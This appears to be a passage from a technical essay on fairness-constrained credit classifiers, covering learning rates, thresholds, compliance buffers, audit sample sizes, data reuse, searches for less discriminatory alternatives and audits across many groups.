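With γ = 5, ten times as much data reduces the probability term by a factor of 5.6 but the threshold term by only 4.0. At 10,000 records, ignoring the unknown constants, the probability term is 0.0010 and the threshold term is 0.0040. With γ = 1 they are 0.10 and 0.0001, so the developer can practically ignore the error from estimating the thresholds.

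The threshold term will rarely dominate in practice, because it does so only if γ is well above 1. Suppose that η crosses the threshold continuously within a populated region of the feature space. If β is at least 1, η cannot change too abruptly, so the share of people within ε of the threshold is at least of order ε, and γ cannot exceed 1. For γ to be large enough, the applicants the lender should accept and those it should refuse would have to form separate clusters, with η approaching the threshold only in a few places. Credit applicants are unlikely to be divided so neatly, so for most lenders the main statistical difficulty is still predicting who will repay.

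### Why no method can do better

Both terms come from populations that are too similar for n records to distinguish but that require different decisions.

For the probability term, divide the feature space into small cells of width h. In each cell, let η be slightly above or slightly below the threshold, independently of the other cells. Smoothness limits the difference to about h^β. A cell contains about nh^d of the training records, and these are too few to tell which side of the threshold the cell is on as long as

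nh^d × h^(2β) is at most about 1.

The largest such h is n^(−1/(2β+d)), so the developer can't tell which side of the threshold η is on when the two differ by about ε = n^(−β/(2β+d)). The margin condition allows a share of about ε^γ of people to be in such cells. Any method misclassifies a substantial fraction of them, and each mistake adds about ε to the loss. The total is about ε^(γ+1), which is the probability term.

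For example, with six features, β = 1 and 10,000 records, each cell spans about a third of each feature's range. This gives about 1,000 cells with about ten records each, and ten records of repayment or default are too few to show reliably whether η is slightly above or below the threshold.

Two populations are enough for the threshold term. Suppose the outcome probabilities are the same in both, but the share of group 1 with a very high η differs by about 1/√n. A sample of n records cannot reliably detect this difference, because the observed share varies by about that much. But the difference changes group 1's acceptance rate, so the two populations need different thresholds to bring the gap down to the tolerance.

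Let Δ be the difference between the thresholds. Moving a threshold by Δ changes the acceptance rate by about Δ^γ, so

Δ^γ ≈ 1/√n, which means Δ ≈ n^(−1/(2γ)).

A method that has the right threshold for one population makes wrong decisions about a share Δ^γ of people in the other. Each wrong decision adds about Δ to the loss, for a total of Δ^(γ+1), which is the threshold term.

With 10,000 records, the acceptance rate is uncertain by about 0.01. If γ is 1, the threshold is also uncertain by about 0.01. If γ is 5, the threshold is uncertain by about 0.40, because so few people are near it that a large shift barely changes the acceptance rate. A developer whose unrestricted classifier is comfortably within the tolerance avoids this uncertainty, since both thresholds are then known to be one half.

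In experiments, Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, found that estimating group thresholds can be highly sensitive to noise. They also warn that with a small sample, a developer who imposes several fairness limits at once may find that no classifier appears to satisfy them all. Their alternative starts with a trained model and finds which combinations of true and false positive rates it can achieve in each group. It then picks the best combination within the limits and randomizes among a few thresholds to achieve it. On COMPAS and census income data, this method approximately satisfied three kinds of fairness limit while changing few of the original model's decisions.

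### FairBayes-DDP+

Zeng and colleagues' method, FairBayes-DDP+, replaces the unknown quantities in the formula for the best classifier with estimates:

1. The developer estimates each group's share of the population, and how the probability of a good outcome depends on the features in each group.
2. The developer calculates the gap that would result from accepting everyone whose estimated probability is above one half. If it is within the tolerance, t stays at zero.
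3. Otherwise the developer moves t away from zero, which shifts the two groups' thresholds in opposite directions, until the estimated gap is down to the tolerance.
4. The developer accepts people whose estimated probability is above their group's threshold, adjusted by a small offset. The offset matters only for people very close to the threshold.

The developer trains the probability model once and then searches for a single number. To try a different tolerance, the developer repeats only the search, which is quick, whereas a method that builds the limit into the training would require retraining the model.

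Zeng and colleagues prove that the method's fairness-aware excess risk shrinks at the rate in the lower bound, so no other method has a better worst-case rate. They also prove that the gap exceeds δ by at most order n^(−1/2).

The guarantee on the gap does not get worse as the number of features grows. To estimate the gap at a given pair of thresholds, the developer only has to count how many people in each group are above them. The count is right for the classifier the developer has built, even if its estimated probabilities are poor. A bad model with well-chosen thresholds can therefore have a gap close to the tolerance and still make many mistakes.

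Zeng and colleagues assume that the training data include the outcome for everyone in the sample, but a lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. If those people differ from the borrowers it accepted, its estimates of the probability of repayment may be wrong however much data it has. Its estimate of the gap in approval rates between groups is still sound as long as it counts all applicants.

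Even if the true gap can exceed δ by at most order n^(−1/2), it may still violate the limit. The developer moves the thresholds until the estimated gap equals δ, and the true gap is then about as likely to be above δ as below it. In the example, with 1,000 records per group, the standard error of the gap is about 0.022, so a true gap of 0.12 would not be surprising.

### The simulation and the census data

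In a simulation, Zeng and colleagues found that the average gap of FairBayes-DDP+ fell from 0.066 with 100 training records to 0.010 with 12,800. If it had shrunk in proportion to 1/√n, it would have fallen to 0.006.

It is not clear how they measured such small gaps. They describe a test set of 1,000 people. If it contained 500 from each group and the acceptance rates were near one half, a classifier with no true gap would show an average absolute gap of about 0.025 by chance, so the average over many independent test sets could not be as low as 0.010. They may have used a single test set for every repetition and happened to get one with a small sampling error, averaged positive and negative gaps before taking the absolute value, or calculated the gaps from the simulated population itself.

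The figures are plausible as true population gaps. A developer aiming for parity between two groups of equal size, with acceptance rates near one half, would get an average gap of about 0.08 after choosing thresholds from 100 records and about 0.007 after choosing them from 12,800. The simulation is therefore reasonable evidence that the gap shrinks at about the predicted rate, but not evidence of its exact size at 12,800 records.

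On the Adult census records, the method's average disparity was 0.096 with a tolerance of 0.10, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that it controls disparity at the level the user specifies. They also found that it ran faster than several competing methods and had a better trade-off between accuracy and disparity.

Some classifiers may have exceeded the tolerance even though the average gap was below it. If the gaps in the 1,000 repetitions had a standard deviation of 0.01, about a third of the classifiers would have exceeded 0.10. A developer deploys only one classifier, so how often the method breaks the limit matters more to them than its average gap.

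### Guaranteeing compliance

Hou and Zhang require a learning method to produce a classifier whose disparity is within the tolerance with a stated probability, such as 95 percent. This guarantee must hold at the developer's actual sample size and for any population. They say none of the four closest earlier methods offers this. They describe the guarantee of Zeng and colleagues as asymptotic because it lets the disparity exceed the tolerance by an amount that disappears only as the sample grows.

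Hou and Zhang's method takes any classifier trained without a fairness limit and adjusts its decisions afterwards. With two groups, the adjustment requires choosing only one number, as in FairBayes-DDP+. The developer does not need to know how the original classifier works. Hou and Zhang also prove that no method with the same guarantee can reduce the excess error rate faster, apart from logarithmic factors. Their main example is equality of opportunity, which compares true positive rates, and they extend the method to other measures.

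To get such a guarantee, the developer has to aim below the tolerance. Suppose the lender in the example has a good model of repayment and chooses its thresholds using 1,000 separate records from each group. Under the normal approximation, it has to allow 1.645 standard errors, or about 0.037, for sampling error, so it moves its thresholds until the estimated gap is 0.063 instead of 0.10.

The allowance causes about 25 extra mistakes per 10,000 applicants, on top of the 45 caused by the limit itself. Fairness-aware excess risk would count fewer than 3 of the 25, because the smaller gap offsets the rest. The allowance is proportional to 1/√n, and so is the number of extra mistakes when the allowance is small. Fairness-aware excess risk shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n in this example, where γ is 1. Hou and Zhang's objection therefore matters a good deal to a developer who has to comply,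 because the measure leaves out most of the extra mistakes that come with a reliable guarantee.

With little data, ordinary thresholds may not be able to meet the guarantee. If the lender had only 100 records per group, the allowance would be 0.116, which is more than the tolerance. At acceptance rates near one half, even thresholds with an estimated gap of zero would not meet the guarantee. The lender would have to decide some applications without looking at the features, for example by lot, to reduce the possible gap.

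To pass an outside audit as well, the developer has to aim lower still.

### When the classifier cannot see the group

Group-specific thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group and use it in the decision. Hou and Zhang point out that regulations or contracts may forbid this, citing the US Supreme Court's ban on using race in college admissions. In their "group-blind" setting, the training data include each person's group, but the finished classifier uses only the other features.

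A group-blind classifier can still reduce the gap, because features such as address or income carry some information about the group. Let r₁ and r₀ be the probabilities, given an applicant's features, that they belong to group 1 and group 0. Accepting the applicant changes the gap on average by

(r₁/w₁ − r₀/w₀)/N.

The best rule then accepts the applicant if 2η − 1 is greater than t × (r₁/w₁ − r₀/w₀), where η is now the probability of repaying given the features alone. The threshold varies with how strongly each applicant's features suggest one group or the other.

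A lender has much weaker control over the gap when it must infer an applicant's group from other features than when it knows the group. With two groups of equal size, accepting a known member of group 1 raises the gap by 2/N. If, based on the features, an applicant has only a 60 percent chance of being in group 1, the average change is 0.4/N. The lender then has to change five times as many decisions to achieve the same reduction, and it will refuse some people from group 0 in the process.

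The developer also has to estimate r₁ and r₀ from data, and errors in these estimates add to the excess error rate. Hou and Zhang call the difference from the group-aware setting the cost of group-blindness. They find that when the limit is too strict, the excess error rate of even the best group-blind method may approach a constant instead of shrinking, which rules out useful predictions. A ban on using the group in decisions can therefore conflict with a strict limit on the gap.

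### Setting thresholds without knowing outcomes

Measuring the gap does not require outcomes, so *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) uses two datasets. The developer trains a model on n records with outcomes, then sets the thresholds using N further records that contain only features and group membership.

This division suits a lender because the lender can set its thresholds without waiting for repayments. It can control the gap using every applicant whose group it knows, including those it refused.

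Say and colleagues also protect the people in the data through differential privacy, which requires that replacing any one person's record has little effect on the result. They add random noise when training the model, estimating the groups' shares and choosing the adjustments. Their method handles more than two possible decisions. It scores each decision by multiplying the estimated probability by the group's share, then adding or subtracting an adjustment that depends on the group. With only two decisions, choosing the higher score is the same as using the thresholds 1/2 + t/(2w₁) and 1/2 − t/(2w₀).

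Say and colleagues prove that the gap exceeds its target by at most order log(N)/√N. The best methods without privacy achieve a constant divided by √N, so in theory privacy adds only a logarithmic factor. That factor is not small at realistic sample sizes. Leaving aside constants, 1/√N is 0.010 and log(N)/√N is 0.092 with 10,000 records, and they are 0.001 and 0.014 with a million. The error in practice can be much smaller than such a bound. In their experiments, Say and colleagues report state-of-the-art trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and privacy.

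Neither result helps a very small lender much. In the example, a year of data with 100 applicants per group would let the lender estimate the gap only with a standard error of 0.07. Recording the applicants it refused gives the lender more data for setting its thresholds, but it may still need several years of applications to set them accurately enough for a tolerance of 0.10.

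## Do the learner's costs carry over to the auditor?

Most of the reasons a learner needs many samples do not apply to an auditor. A developer has to estimate how likely each kind of applicant is to repay, and then the right threshold for each group. An auditor who checks the finished classifier estimates only two acceptance rates, so the error in the estimated gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n however complicated the classifier is. The developer's uncertainty still affects the audit indirectly, because a developer who is unsure of the true gap has to aim well below the limit to be confident of passing. An auditor faces the learning problem directly only when asked whether a better classifier was possible.

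### Two acceptance rates

Suppose the classifier is final and accepts a random member of group 1 with probability p₁. However many features that person has, the auditor records only a yes or a no, which behaves like the toss of a biased coin. With n decisions per group, the standard error of the observed gap is √(V/n), as in the sample-size formula. V depends only on the two acceptance rates, so the smoothness β, the number of features d and the margin exponent γ do not enter the formula. Halving the standard error takes four times as many decisions, for any classifier and any population.

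The number of records the developer needs is much harder to predict. When β and γ are both 1, the lower bound of Zeng and colleagues implies that halving the worst-case excess risk takes 16 times as many records with six features and 2,048 times as many with twenty. These are worst cases, and real populations are often easier to learn about. The developer's rate can even be faster than the auditor's, so the auditor's real advantage is knowing the rate without knowing anything about the population. With six features, β = 1 and γ = 5, for example, the excess risk shrinks as n^(−0.60), while the auditor's error shrinks as n^(−0.50).

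Error in the thresholds also does not carry over to the auditor. Suppose only 1 percent of group 1 has an estimated repayment probability between 0.45 and 0.60. Moving the group's threshold across this range changes its acceptance rate by one percentage point. A developer with 1,000 records per group cannot locate the right threshold within the range, because the standard error of the gap is about two points. The auditor does not need to locate it, because the gap is nearly the same wherever in the range the threshold is.

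Zeng and colleagues illustrate this by plotting curves of the gap against the adjustment t. The flatter the curve, the harder it is to find the right adjustment. In the previous section's example with γ = 5 and 10,000 records, the thresholds were uncertain by about 0.40 because moving them that far changes the gap by only about 0.01.

| | Developer learning a classifier | Auditor measuring its gap |
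|---|---|---|
| Quantities to estimate | Repayment probability for every kind of applicant, and a threshold for each group | Two acceptance rates |
| Records | Features, group and outcome | Decision and group |
| Assumptions | Smoothness, margin and density conditions, and independent records | Independent random decisions from a classifier that is already final |
| Rate | n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)), for fairness-aware excess risk | n^(−1/2), for the gap |
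| Data needed to halve the error, if β = γ = 1 | 16 times as much with 6 features, 2,048 times with 20 | 4 times as much |
| Sample size | No usable number, because the constants are unknown | 1,082 per group for the lender |

Zeng and colleagues prove the developer's rate, and the auditor's rate follows from the variance of a proportion. Neither they nor Hou and Zhang analyse an outside audit, so the comparison between the two rates is an inference from their results.

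### The developer's buffer

As shown in the previous section, a developer who tunes the thresholds until the observed gap is exactly 0.10 ends up with a true gap above 0.10 about half the time. If the developer tunes on 5,000 decisions per group, at the lender's acceptance rates, the standard error of the gap is 0.0094, so the true gap will usually be between 0.08 and 0.12. An audit of 1,082 decisions per group would pass only about 7 percent of such classifiers. An audit of 10,000 per group would pass about 17 percent, because a larger sample makes it easier to identify those with a true gap below the limit. Even an audit with unlimited data would pass only about half.

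To have a good chance of passing, the developer needs a buffer with two parts. One part covers the error in tuning, so that the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true gap is no larger than intended. The other is the margin that gives a compliant classifier an 80 percent chance of passing the audit. The largest gap the developer can aim for is

target = δ − 1.645 × √(V / tuning decisions) − 2.487 × √(V / audited decisions),

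where both counts are per group, V is 0.4375 for the lender, and 2.487 is the sum of 1.645 and 0.842 from the sample-size formula. With 5,000 tuning decisions and 1,082 audited ones, the buffer is 0.015 + 0.050, and the target is about 0.035. If the auditor examines 10,000 decisions per group, the second part falls to 0.016 and the target rises to about 0.068.

This plan is cautious. A developer who aims for 0.035 has about a 93 percent overall chance of passing the smaller audit, because the true gap is usually smaller than the bound the developer planned for. A developer who accepts an overall chance of 80 percent could aim for about 0.048 with the smaller audit and 0.079 with the larger one.

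On the Adult census data, Zeng and colleagues report that their method became less accurate as the limit on disparity tightened. It was right 80.5 percent of the time with a limit of 0.10, 80.0 percent with 0.06, 79.7 percent with 0.04 and 79.1 percent with zero. The table below interpolates between these figures. The figures are only illustrative for a lender, because the Adult experiment predicted high incomes from three features and compared men with women.

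| Tuning decisions per group | Audited decisions per group | Target gap | Accuracy on Adult at that gap | Extra mistakes per 10,000, compared with a limit of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,082 | 0.035 | 79.6% | about 90 |
| 2,625 | 3,457 | 0.051 | 79.9% | about 60 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.068 | 80.1% | about 40 |

The first two rows use the same total of 6,082 decisions per group. Moving some of them from tuning to the audit raises the target from 0.035 to 0.051 without requiring more data. The best split under this plan gives about 57 percent of the decisions to the audit. A developer who keeps most of the data for tuning therefore ends up with a stricter target and a less accurate classifier than necessary.

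By the same formula, the buffer uses up the whole tolerance of 0.10 if a small lender has fewer than about 1,500 decisions per group in total, even with the best division. A lender that receives 100 applications per group a year would need about fifteen years of applications before it could plan to pass, and even then it would have to aim for a gap of zero.

### How large the tuning allowance must be

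When the classifier may use the group, the allowance for tuning error is valid even though the developer chose the thresholds by looking at the data. The developer adjusts only one number, t, and both the true and the observed gap fall steadily as t increases. Let t* be the setting at which the true gap is exactly δ. If the developer stops at a setting where the true gap is still above δ, that setting is below t*. The observed gap at t* is then no larger than the observed gap where the developer stopped, which is the target. So the developer ends up above the limit only if one particular classifier, with a true gap of δ, has an observed gap no larger than the target in the tuning sample. This is the same event as a false certificate in an ordinary audit, and the same calculation limits its probability.

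McDiarmid's inequality gives the developer an allowance for sampling error of √(ln(1/0.05)/n), where n is the number of decisions per group, and it holds for any population. With 5,000 decisions per group, the allowance is 0.024, compared with 0.015 under the normal approximation. The scoring model must be trained on separate data, and the groups' shares of the population must be known.

Hou and Zhang also prove a more general result, which covers classifiers without access to group membership and measures for which the gap need not fall steadily. Its constants are so large that, for demographic parity with a tolerance of 0.10 and 95 percent confidence, the condition requires about 57 million tuning decisions per group. They say they did not look for the smallest valid allowance, and their experiments use a much smaller one of the form √(ln(1/0.05)/n).

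In one simulation, they set a limit of 0.08 on the difference in true positive rates and did not let the classifier see group membership. A competing method with no buffer had an average difference of 0.082, but in the worst 5 percent of runs the difference was at least 0.157. With the buffer, the average difference was 0.043, and in the worst 5 percent of runs it was at least 0.091. The buffer also raised the error rate from 27.8 to 31.2 percent.

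On the Adult data, the buffer barely affected the error rate, which was 15.0 or 15.1 percent at every limit tested. The unrestricted classifier probably had a difference only slightly above these limits, so there was little to correct. Even with the buffer, the difference measured on test data exceeded the limit in more than 5 percent of runs. With a limit of 0.04, for instance, the 95th percentile of the measured difference was about 0.06. Some of this excess may be sampling error in the test data, since few women in the Adult records have high incomes. Sampling error can also cause a developer who meets the limit to fail an audit.

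Hou and Zhang also prove that the buffer raises the error rate by at most an amount proportional to the buffer's size times t, the price of the gap. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no method can avoid this increase when the classifier is allowed to use group membership.

### Why the auditor needs fresh decisions

An auditor needs a sample that the developer did not use to tune the thresholds. If the developer adjusts them until the observed gap in 1,082 decisions per group is 0.066, just below the auditor's cutoff of 0.067, and hands over those same decisions, the auditor will find the same gap and pass the classifier. This would happen whether the true gap was 0.03 or 0.12, so the auditor could not tell a violating classifier from a compliant one.

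Reuse is worse when the developer has tried many models. If the developer tries 20 models whose true gaps are all just over the limit, each has a 5 percent chance of passing on a given sample. If their sampling errors were independent, at least one would pass about 64 percent of the time. Models trained on the same data make many of the same decisions, which lowers this figure, but the auditor cannot calculate a correction without knowing how many models the developer tried and how similar they were.

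Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, study developers who retrain a model with different random seeds and keep the one with the smallest measured gap. The chosen model's measured gap is small partly by luck, so its true gap tends to be larger, an example of regression to the mean. Measuring the gap again on fresh data removes the problem, because luck in the developer's sample does not carry over to a new one.

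A similar bias arises if the developer trains the scoring model and sets the thresholds on the same records. A flexible model fits its training records too closely, often more so in the smaller group, so its acceptance rates on those records can differ from its rates on new applicants. Hou and Zhang use separate records for each stage. On the Adult dataset, they trained the model on 16,000 records, set the thresholds on another 16,000 and tested the result on the remaining 16,842.

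The auditor can get fresh decisions without new applicants by setting aside a random part of the lender's past applications before development begins, then running the final classifier on them. The lender must not see how candidate models perform on these records. If the lender fails the audit and retunes the classifier, the auditor needs another fresh sample.

### When the question is whether a better model exists

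American discrimination law sometimes requires plaintiffs to prove something harder than the size of the gap. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe the three steps of a disparate-impact case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. The plaintiff first shows a disparity. The employer can answer that the practice serves a business need. The plaintiff then has to show that a less discriminatory alternative was available, meaning a practice that would have met the same need with less disparity and without undue hardship.

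Measuring the classifier in use does not show whether a more accurate one with the same gap is possible. In the previous section's example, the best classifier with a gap of 0.10 misclassifies 29.2 percent of applicants. Suppose the lender's classifier has the same gap but misclassifies 31 percent. With enough recorded outcomes, an auditor can measure the 31 percent directly, but would need the repayment probabilities to know that 29.2 percent was possible. The smoothness of those probabilities and the number of features therefore matter to the auditor as they do to the developer.

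How much an auditor has to do depends on what they are trying to prove. To prove that an alternative exists, they need to find only one and measure it on fresh data, as in an ordinary audit of two classifiers. The search may be difficult, but checking the result does not depend on β or d. Suppose the alternative decides differently from the lender's classifier for 10 percent of applicants and is equally accurate. Showing that it is at most one percentage point less accurate would take about 6,200 applicants with known outcomes, at the usual 5 percent error rate and 80 percent power. To prove that no alternative exists, the auditor must rule out every other classifier, including ones nobody has thought of. Cen and colleagues cite a proof that finding the least discriminatory alternative is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known that would always find it.

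Fresh data are essential here too. Anyone with a file of past applicants and outcomes can construct a rule that accepts exactly the people who repaid, then change a few decisions to shrink the gap. The rule would beat almost any real classifier on that file, but it might be useless for new applicants. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) finds that formal definitions of a less discriminatory algorithm have fundamental problems without held-out data, and argues that a definition must also rely on a standard of reasonableness.

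Econometricians have developed formal tests for whether an algorithm can be improved. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) considers the error rates of two groups. An alternative algorithm counts as an improvement if it is at least as accurate for both groups and divides the errors more fairly between them. The null hypothesis is that no such improvement is possible, meaning that the algorithm is already on the frontier. Rejecting the null shows that a better alternative exists, but failing to reject it does not show that none exists, for the same reason that failing to find a gap does not certify compliance.

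*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) provides a test of whether a firm could reduce disparity without sacrificing accuracy, profit or another stated goal. The test's guarantees hold in large samples, so an auditor cannot use them to calculate how many records are enough.

A lender's records also lack the outcomes of people it refused, and an auditor wants to evaluate alternatives that would have accepted some of those people. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the frontier test to this situation and gives a bootstrap method, which resamples the data, for finding the critical values.

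### Stopping a search for alternatives

Hays and colleagues ask how much the gap would likely shrink if the developer retrained the model once more by the same procedure. This question is narrower than whether any better model exists, and a developer can answer it. The expected gain is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does.

They prove that, with probability 1 − α, the chance of beating the best of t models is at most

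1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

for every t from 2 upwards. The bound holds throughout the search, so the developer can check it after every model and stop at any time. With α = 0.05, it is about 0.11 after 60 models and 0.01 after 1,000. The improvement cannot exceed the best gap so far, because a gap cannot go below zero. If the best gap is 0.05, one more model would therefore reduce it by at most 0.0056 on average after 60 models, and by at most 0.0005 after 1,000.

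The result applies to measured gaps only under an extra assumption about regression to the mean. Roughly, the assumption is that the expected excess of the selected model's true gap over its measured gap does not shrink as the search continues. The paper's formula has this inequality reversed, which must be a slip, because the argument works only in the direction given here. In experiments on income, employment and mortgage data, the gain per extra model after about 60 models was in the hundredths of a percent, far below the general bound. Stronger assumptions about how rare very fair models are give tighter bounds.

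This method avoids needing most of the samples that learning requires because it does not consider most models. A developer who retrains a poor kind of model a thousand times can prove that another retraining is hardly worthwhile, even if a different kind of model would be fairer and more accurate. Hays and colleagues therefore describe their method as one part of a larger search. The method also does not certify the selected model's gap, which still needs an audit on fresh decisions.

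### Predicting the frontier from small models

Cen and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) consider a plaintiff who cannot afford to train a model as large as the employer's. They propose training small models, measuring the trade-off between loss and the gap, and extrapolating to the larger size. Loss here means binary cross-entropy, which penalises a model most for confident wrong predictions.

Their theorem assumes that the features are independent of the group, and that belonging to the disadvantaged group lowers the log-odds of a good outcome by a fixed amount. It bounds the loss of the best model with a given gap G. After some simplification, the bound is

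loss ≤ B + k × [−r ln(1 − a) − (1 − r) ln a + ½(r a/(1 − a) + (1 − r)(1 − a)/a)] + error, where a = s − G.

The constants k, r and s depend only on the population. B, which contains the learning cost, also depends on the model's size and the amount of training data. Following earlier work on large models, Cen and colleagues assume that B falls towards a constant by power laws in the number of parameters and the number of training records. Under this assumption, adding parameters or training records lowers the whole curve without changing its shape.

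The proof of the bound uses models trained on artificial populations in which the group has a stronger or weaker effect on outcomes. These models have different gaps when applied to the real population, so varying the effect traces out the frontier. The proof works only if the best model for every artificial population falls short of the ideal by the same amount, and if each of these models has average scores that are off by the same amount in both groups.

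A plaintiff would use the result as follows:

1. Obtain small samples of the training and test data, and estimates of the size of the employer's model and training set.
2. Train small models with a penalty on the gap, varying the penalty to get different trade-offs.
3. Plot each model's loss against its gap on test data, and take the lower edge of the points as the frontier for small models.
4. Fit the seven constants in the formula, preferably using models of several sizes.
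5. Insert the size of the employer's model and training set, and see how far the employer's model is from the predicted frontier.

Fitting seven constants takes at least seven models, so Cen and colleagues say that "as few as 7" could be enough. Their experiments used far more. They generated 10,000 synthetic people with 20 features, tried 100 penalties and trained three models for each, while varying the model size. Group membership depended on the features, which breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, but the curves still fitted well. They kept the amount of data fixed, so the experiments do not test the extrapolation to larger training sets.

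Many different sets of constants fitted the same points, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The derivation suggests that k should be close to the disadvantaged group's share of the population, which was 0.2 in one experiment, but the fitted value was 0.018. The fitted s was 0.142, and the formula is undefined for gaps larger than that because it requires the logarithm of a negative number. The formula may be useful as a flexible curve, but these constants do not describe the simulated population.

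Cen and colleagues call the method conservative because small models found in practice can only be worse than the true frontier and the theorem gives an upper bound on loss. That argument does not cover errors in the fitted constants. They also suggest choosing a fitted curve that lies below all the observed points, which would make the employer's model look farther from the frontier and so favour the plaintiff. The procedure has no known rate of false findings, so an auditor who used it could not issue a certificate in the sense used here.

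Their gap also differs from the one in a lender's contract because it compares the groups' average scores, not their acceptance rates. If everyone in group 1 scored 0.51 and everyone in group 0 scored 0.49, the gap in average scores would be 0.02, but a lender with a threshold of 0.5 would accept all of group 1 and none of group 0.

The method does compare the employer's model with what was possible given the employer's resources, which any audit of necessity must do. A developer with 2,000 records may fall well short of the best conceivable classifier through no fault of its own. The lower bound of Zeng and colleagues shows that some shortfall is unavoidable, but because its constant is unknown, an auditor cannot use it to calculate how many mistakes are excusable. An auditor judging whether a lender's loss of accuracy was necessary would do better to train competing models on the same amount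 of data and compare them with the lender's on fresh applicants.

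## What if the groups are many, small or unrecorded?

An auditor who has to certify a limit on disparity across many groups needs more decisions about each one, and there may never be enough for small groups. If nobody recorded which group each applicant belongs to, collecting more decisions may not help, and can even make a false certificate more likely.

### One certificate for fourteen groups

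Suppose the lender's contract covers 14 groups, formed from two sexes and seven categories of race or ethnicity, and limits the gap between the largest group and each of the others. The auditor must then make 13 comparisons.

An auditor looking for violators has to correct for the number of tests. If all 13 gaps were exactly at the limit and the tests were independent, testing each at the 5 percent level would wrongly flag at least one group about 49 percent of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5 percent by 13 and test each group at about 0.4 percent.

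A single certificate that every group complies needs no such correction, because the auditor issues it only if all 13 comparisons pass. If one group is over the limit, a false certificate requires that group's own test to pass by mistake, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. Requiring the other 12 tests to pass as well can only lower that chance. An auditor who issues a separate certificate for each group does need the correction, because there are 13 chances to issue a false one.

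The price of the single certificate is power. If each comparison passes 80 percent of the time and they are independent, all 13 pass only about 5 percent of the time. To get an 80 percent chance overall, the auditor can let each comparison fail at most 0.20/13, or 1.5 percent, of the time. In the sample-size formula this replaces 0.842 with 2.16, so the sample per group grows by a factor of

(1.645 + 2.16)² / (1.645 + 0.842)² ≈ 2.3.

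At the lender's acceptance rates and a margin of 0.05, the audit needs about 2,530 decisions from each group and more than 35,000 in total, compared with a total of 2,164 for two groups.

The factor of 2.3 assumes that all 13 gaps are equally close to the limit. If only one or two groups are near the limit, the auditor needs far less extra data, because a group with no gap has a margin of 0.10 and almost never fails, even with 1,082 decisions. The factor grows slowly with the number of comparisons, reaching about 4.3 for 1,000.

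Small groups cause more trouble. If a group makes up 1 percent of applicants, the lender would need about 253,000 applications to supply 2,530 decisions from it. New York City's rules for hiring audits let the auditor leave out categories with less than 2 percent of the data, but a certificate that leaves a group out gives that group no assurance. Merging small groups can hide disparities. If the classifier favours one group by 0.15 and disfavours another of the same size by 0.15, the merged group has a gap of zero.

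### Finding the worst of many groups

The total sample has to grow with the number of groups if the audit must detect a violation in any one of them. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, prove this for |G| equally common groups, measuring each group's gap from the average acceptance rate. To tell a classifier with no gaps from one whose worst gap is at least ε, any test of randomly drawn decisions needs a total on the order of

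|G| / ε².

A classifier that violates the limit may treat only one group differently. The auditor needs about 1/ε² decisions from that group to detect the difference, but only one in |G| decisions comes from it.

They avoid this problem by testing a weaker criterion based on conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance. Here it means the average gap among the worst-treated groups that together make up a chosen share of the population, such as a tenth. For a fixed share and an ε that is not too small, their test needs on the order of √|G|/ε² decisions. They prove that when the groups are equally common, no test of randomly drawn decisions can improve on this square-root dependence on |G|.

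The square root comes from using pairs of people. If acceptance rates differ between groups, the classifier accepts both members of a same-group pair more often than both members of a random pair. With a million equally common groups, a random sample of 10,000 people contains about 50 same-group pairs, although 99 percent of the groups have nobody in the sample. An auditor who can choose whom to sample does better still by picking groups at random and drawing two people from each. The number of decisions needed then doesn't depend on |G|, though it grows as 1/ε⁴. In a simulation with 1,024 equally common groups, a fifth of which had an acceptance rate of 5 percent instead of 50, this method made almost no errors with 100 decisions.

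That simulation favors the measure because many groups were badly treated. Suppose instead that one group out of 1,000 has a gap of 0.50 and the rest have practically none. The worst tenth contains 100 groups, so its average gap is about 0.005, and the classifier would pass at any ordinary tolerance. The conditional value-at-risk is never larger than the worst gap, so a high value proves that some group has a large gap, but a low value does not rule one out. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their test could overlook rare groups.

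They also calculate an upper limit on how many groups an auditor could handle with 50,000 decisions and ε = 0.10. The limit is about 200,000 groups for the worst gap. For the worst tenth, they give about 39 million, though their own formula yields about a billion. Above these limits, every test errs more than 45 percent of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. Neither limit should reassure an auditor, because the calculation does not show that a good test exists below it.

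### Bounds for groups that overlap

The groups in an audit often overlap. Women under 25 are also women, so an unlucky sample affects both groups at once, and the Bonferroni correction ignores this. Cherian and Candès account for it with the bootstrap:

1. The auditor calculates each group's observed disparity, meaning its rate minus a target such as the rate for the whole population.
2. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the records, with replacement, and recalculates every group's disparity.
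3. The auditor notes the largest error among all the groups, after scaling each error to allow for the group's size.
4. After a few hundred repetitions, the auditor takes a high percentile of these largest errors, such as the 90th, and uses it to set the bounds for every group.

The bounds then hold for all groups at once in about 90 percent of large samples, so the auditor can choose which groups to report after seeing the data.

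How the errors are scaled matters a great deal for small groups. In the simplest version, halving a group's share of the data makes its bound four times as wide. Cherian and Candès therefore rescale the errors so that halving the share makes the bound only 1.4 times as wide, as in an ordinary confidence interval. They do this only for groups above a chosen size, which is 1 percent of the data in their experiments. Below that size, each halving again makes the bound four times as wide.

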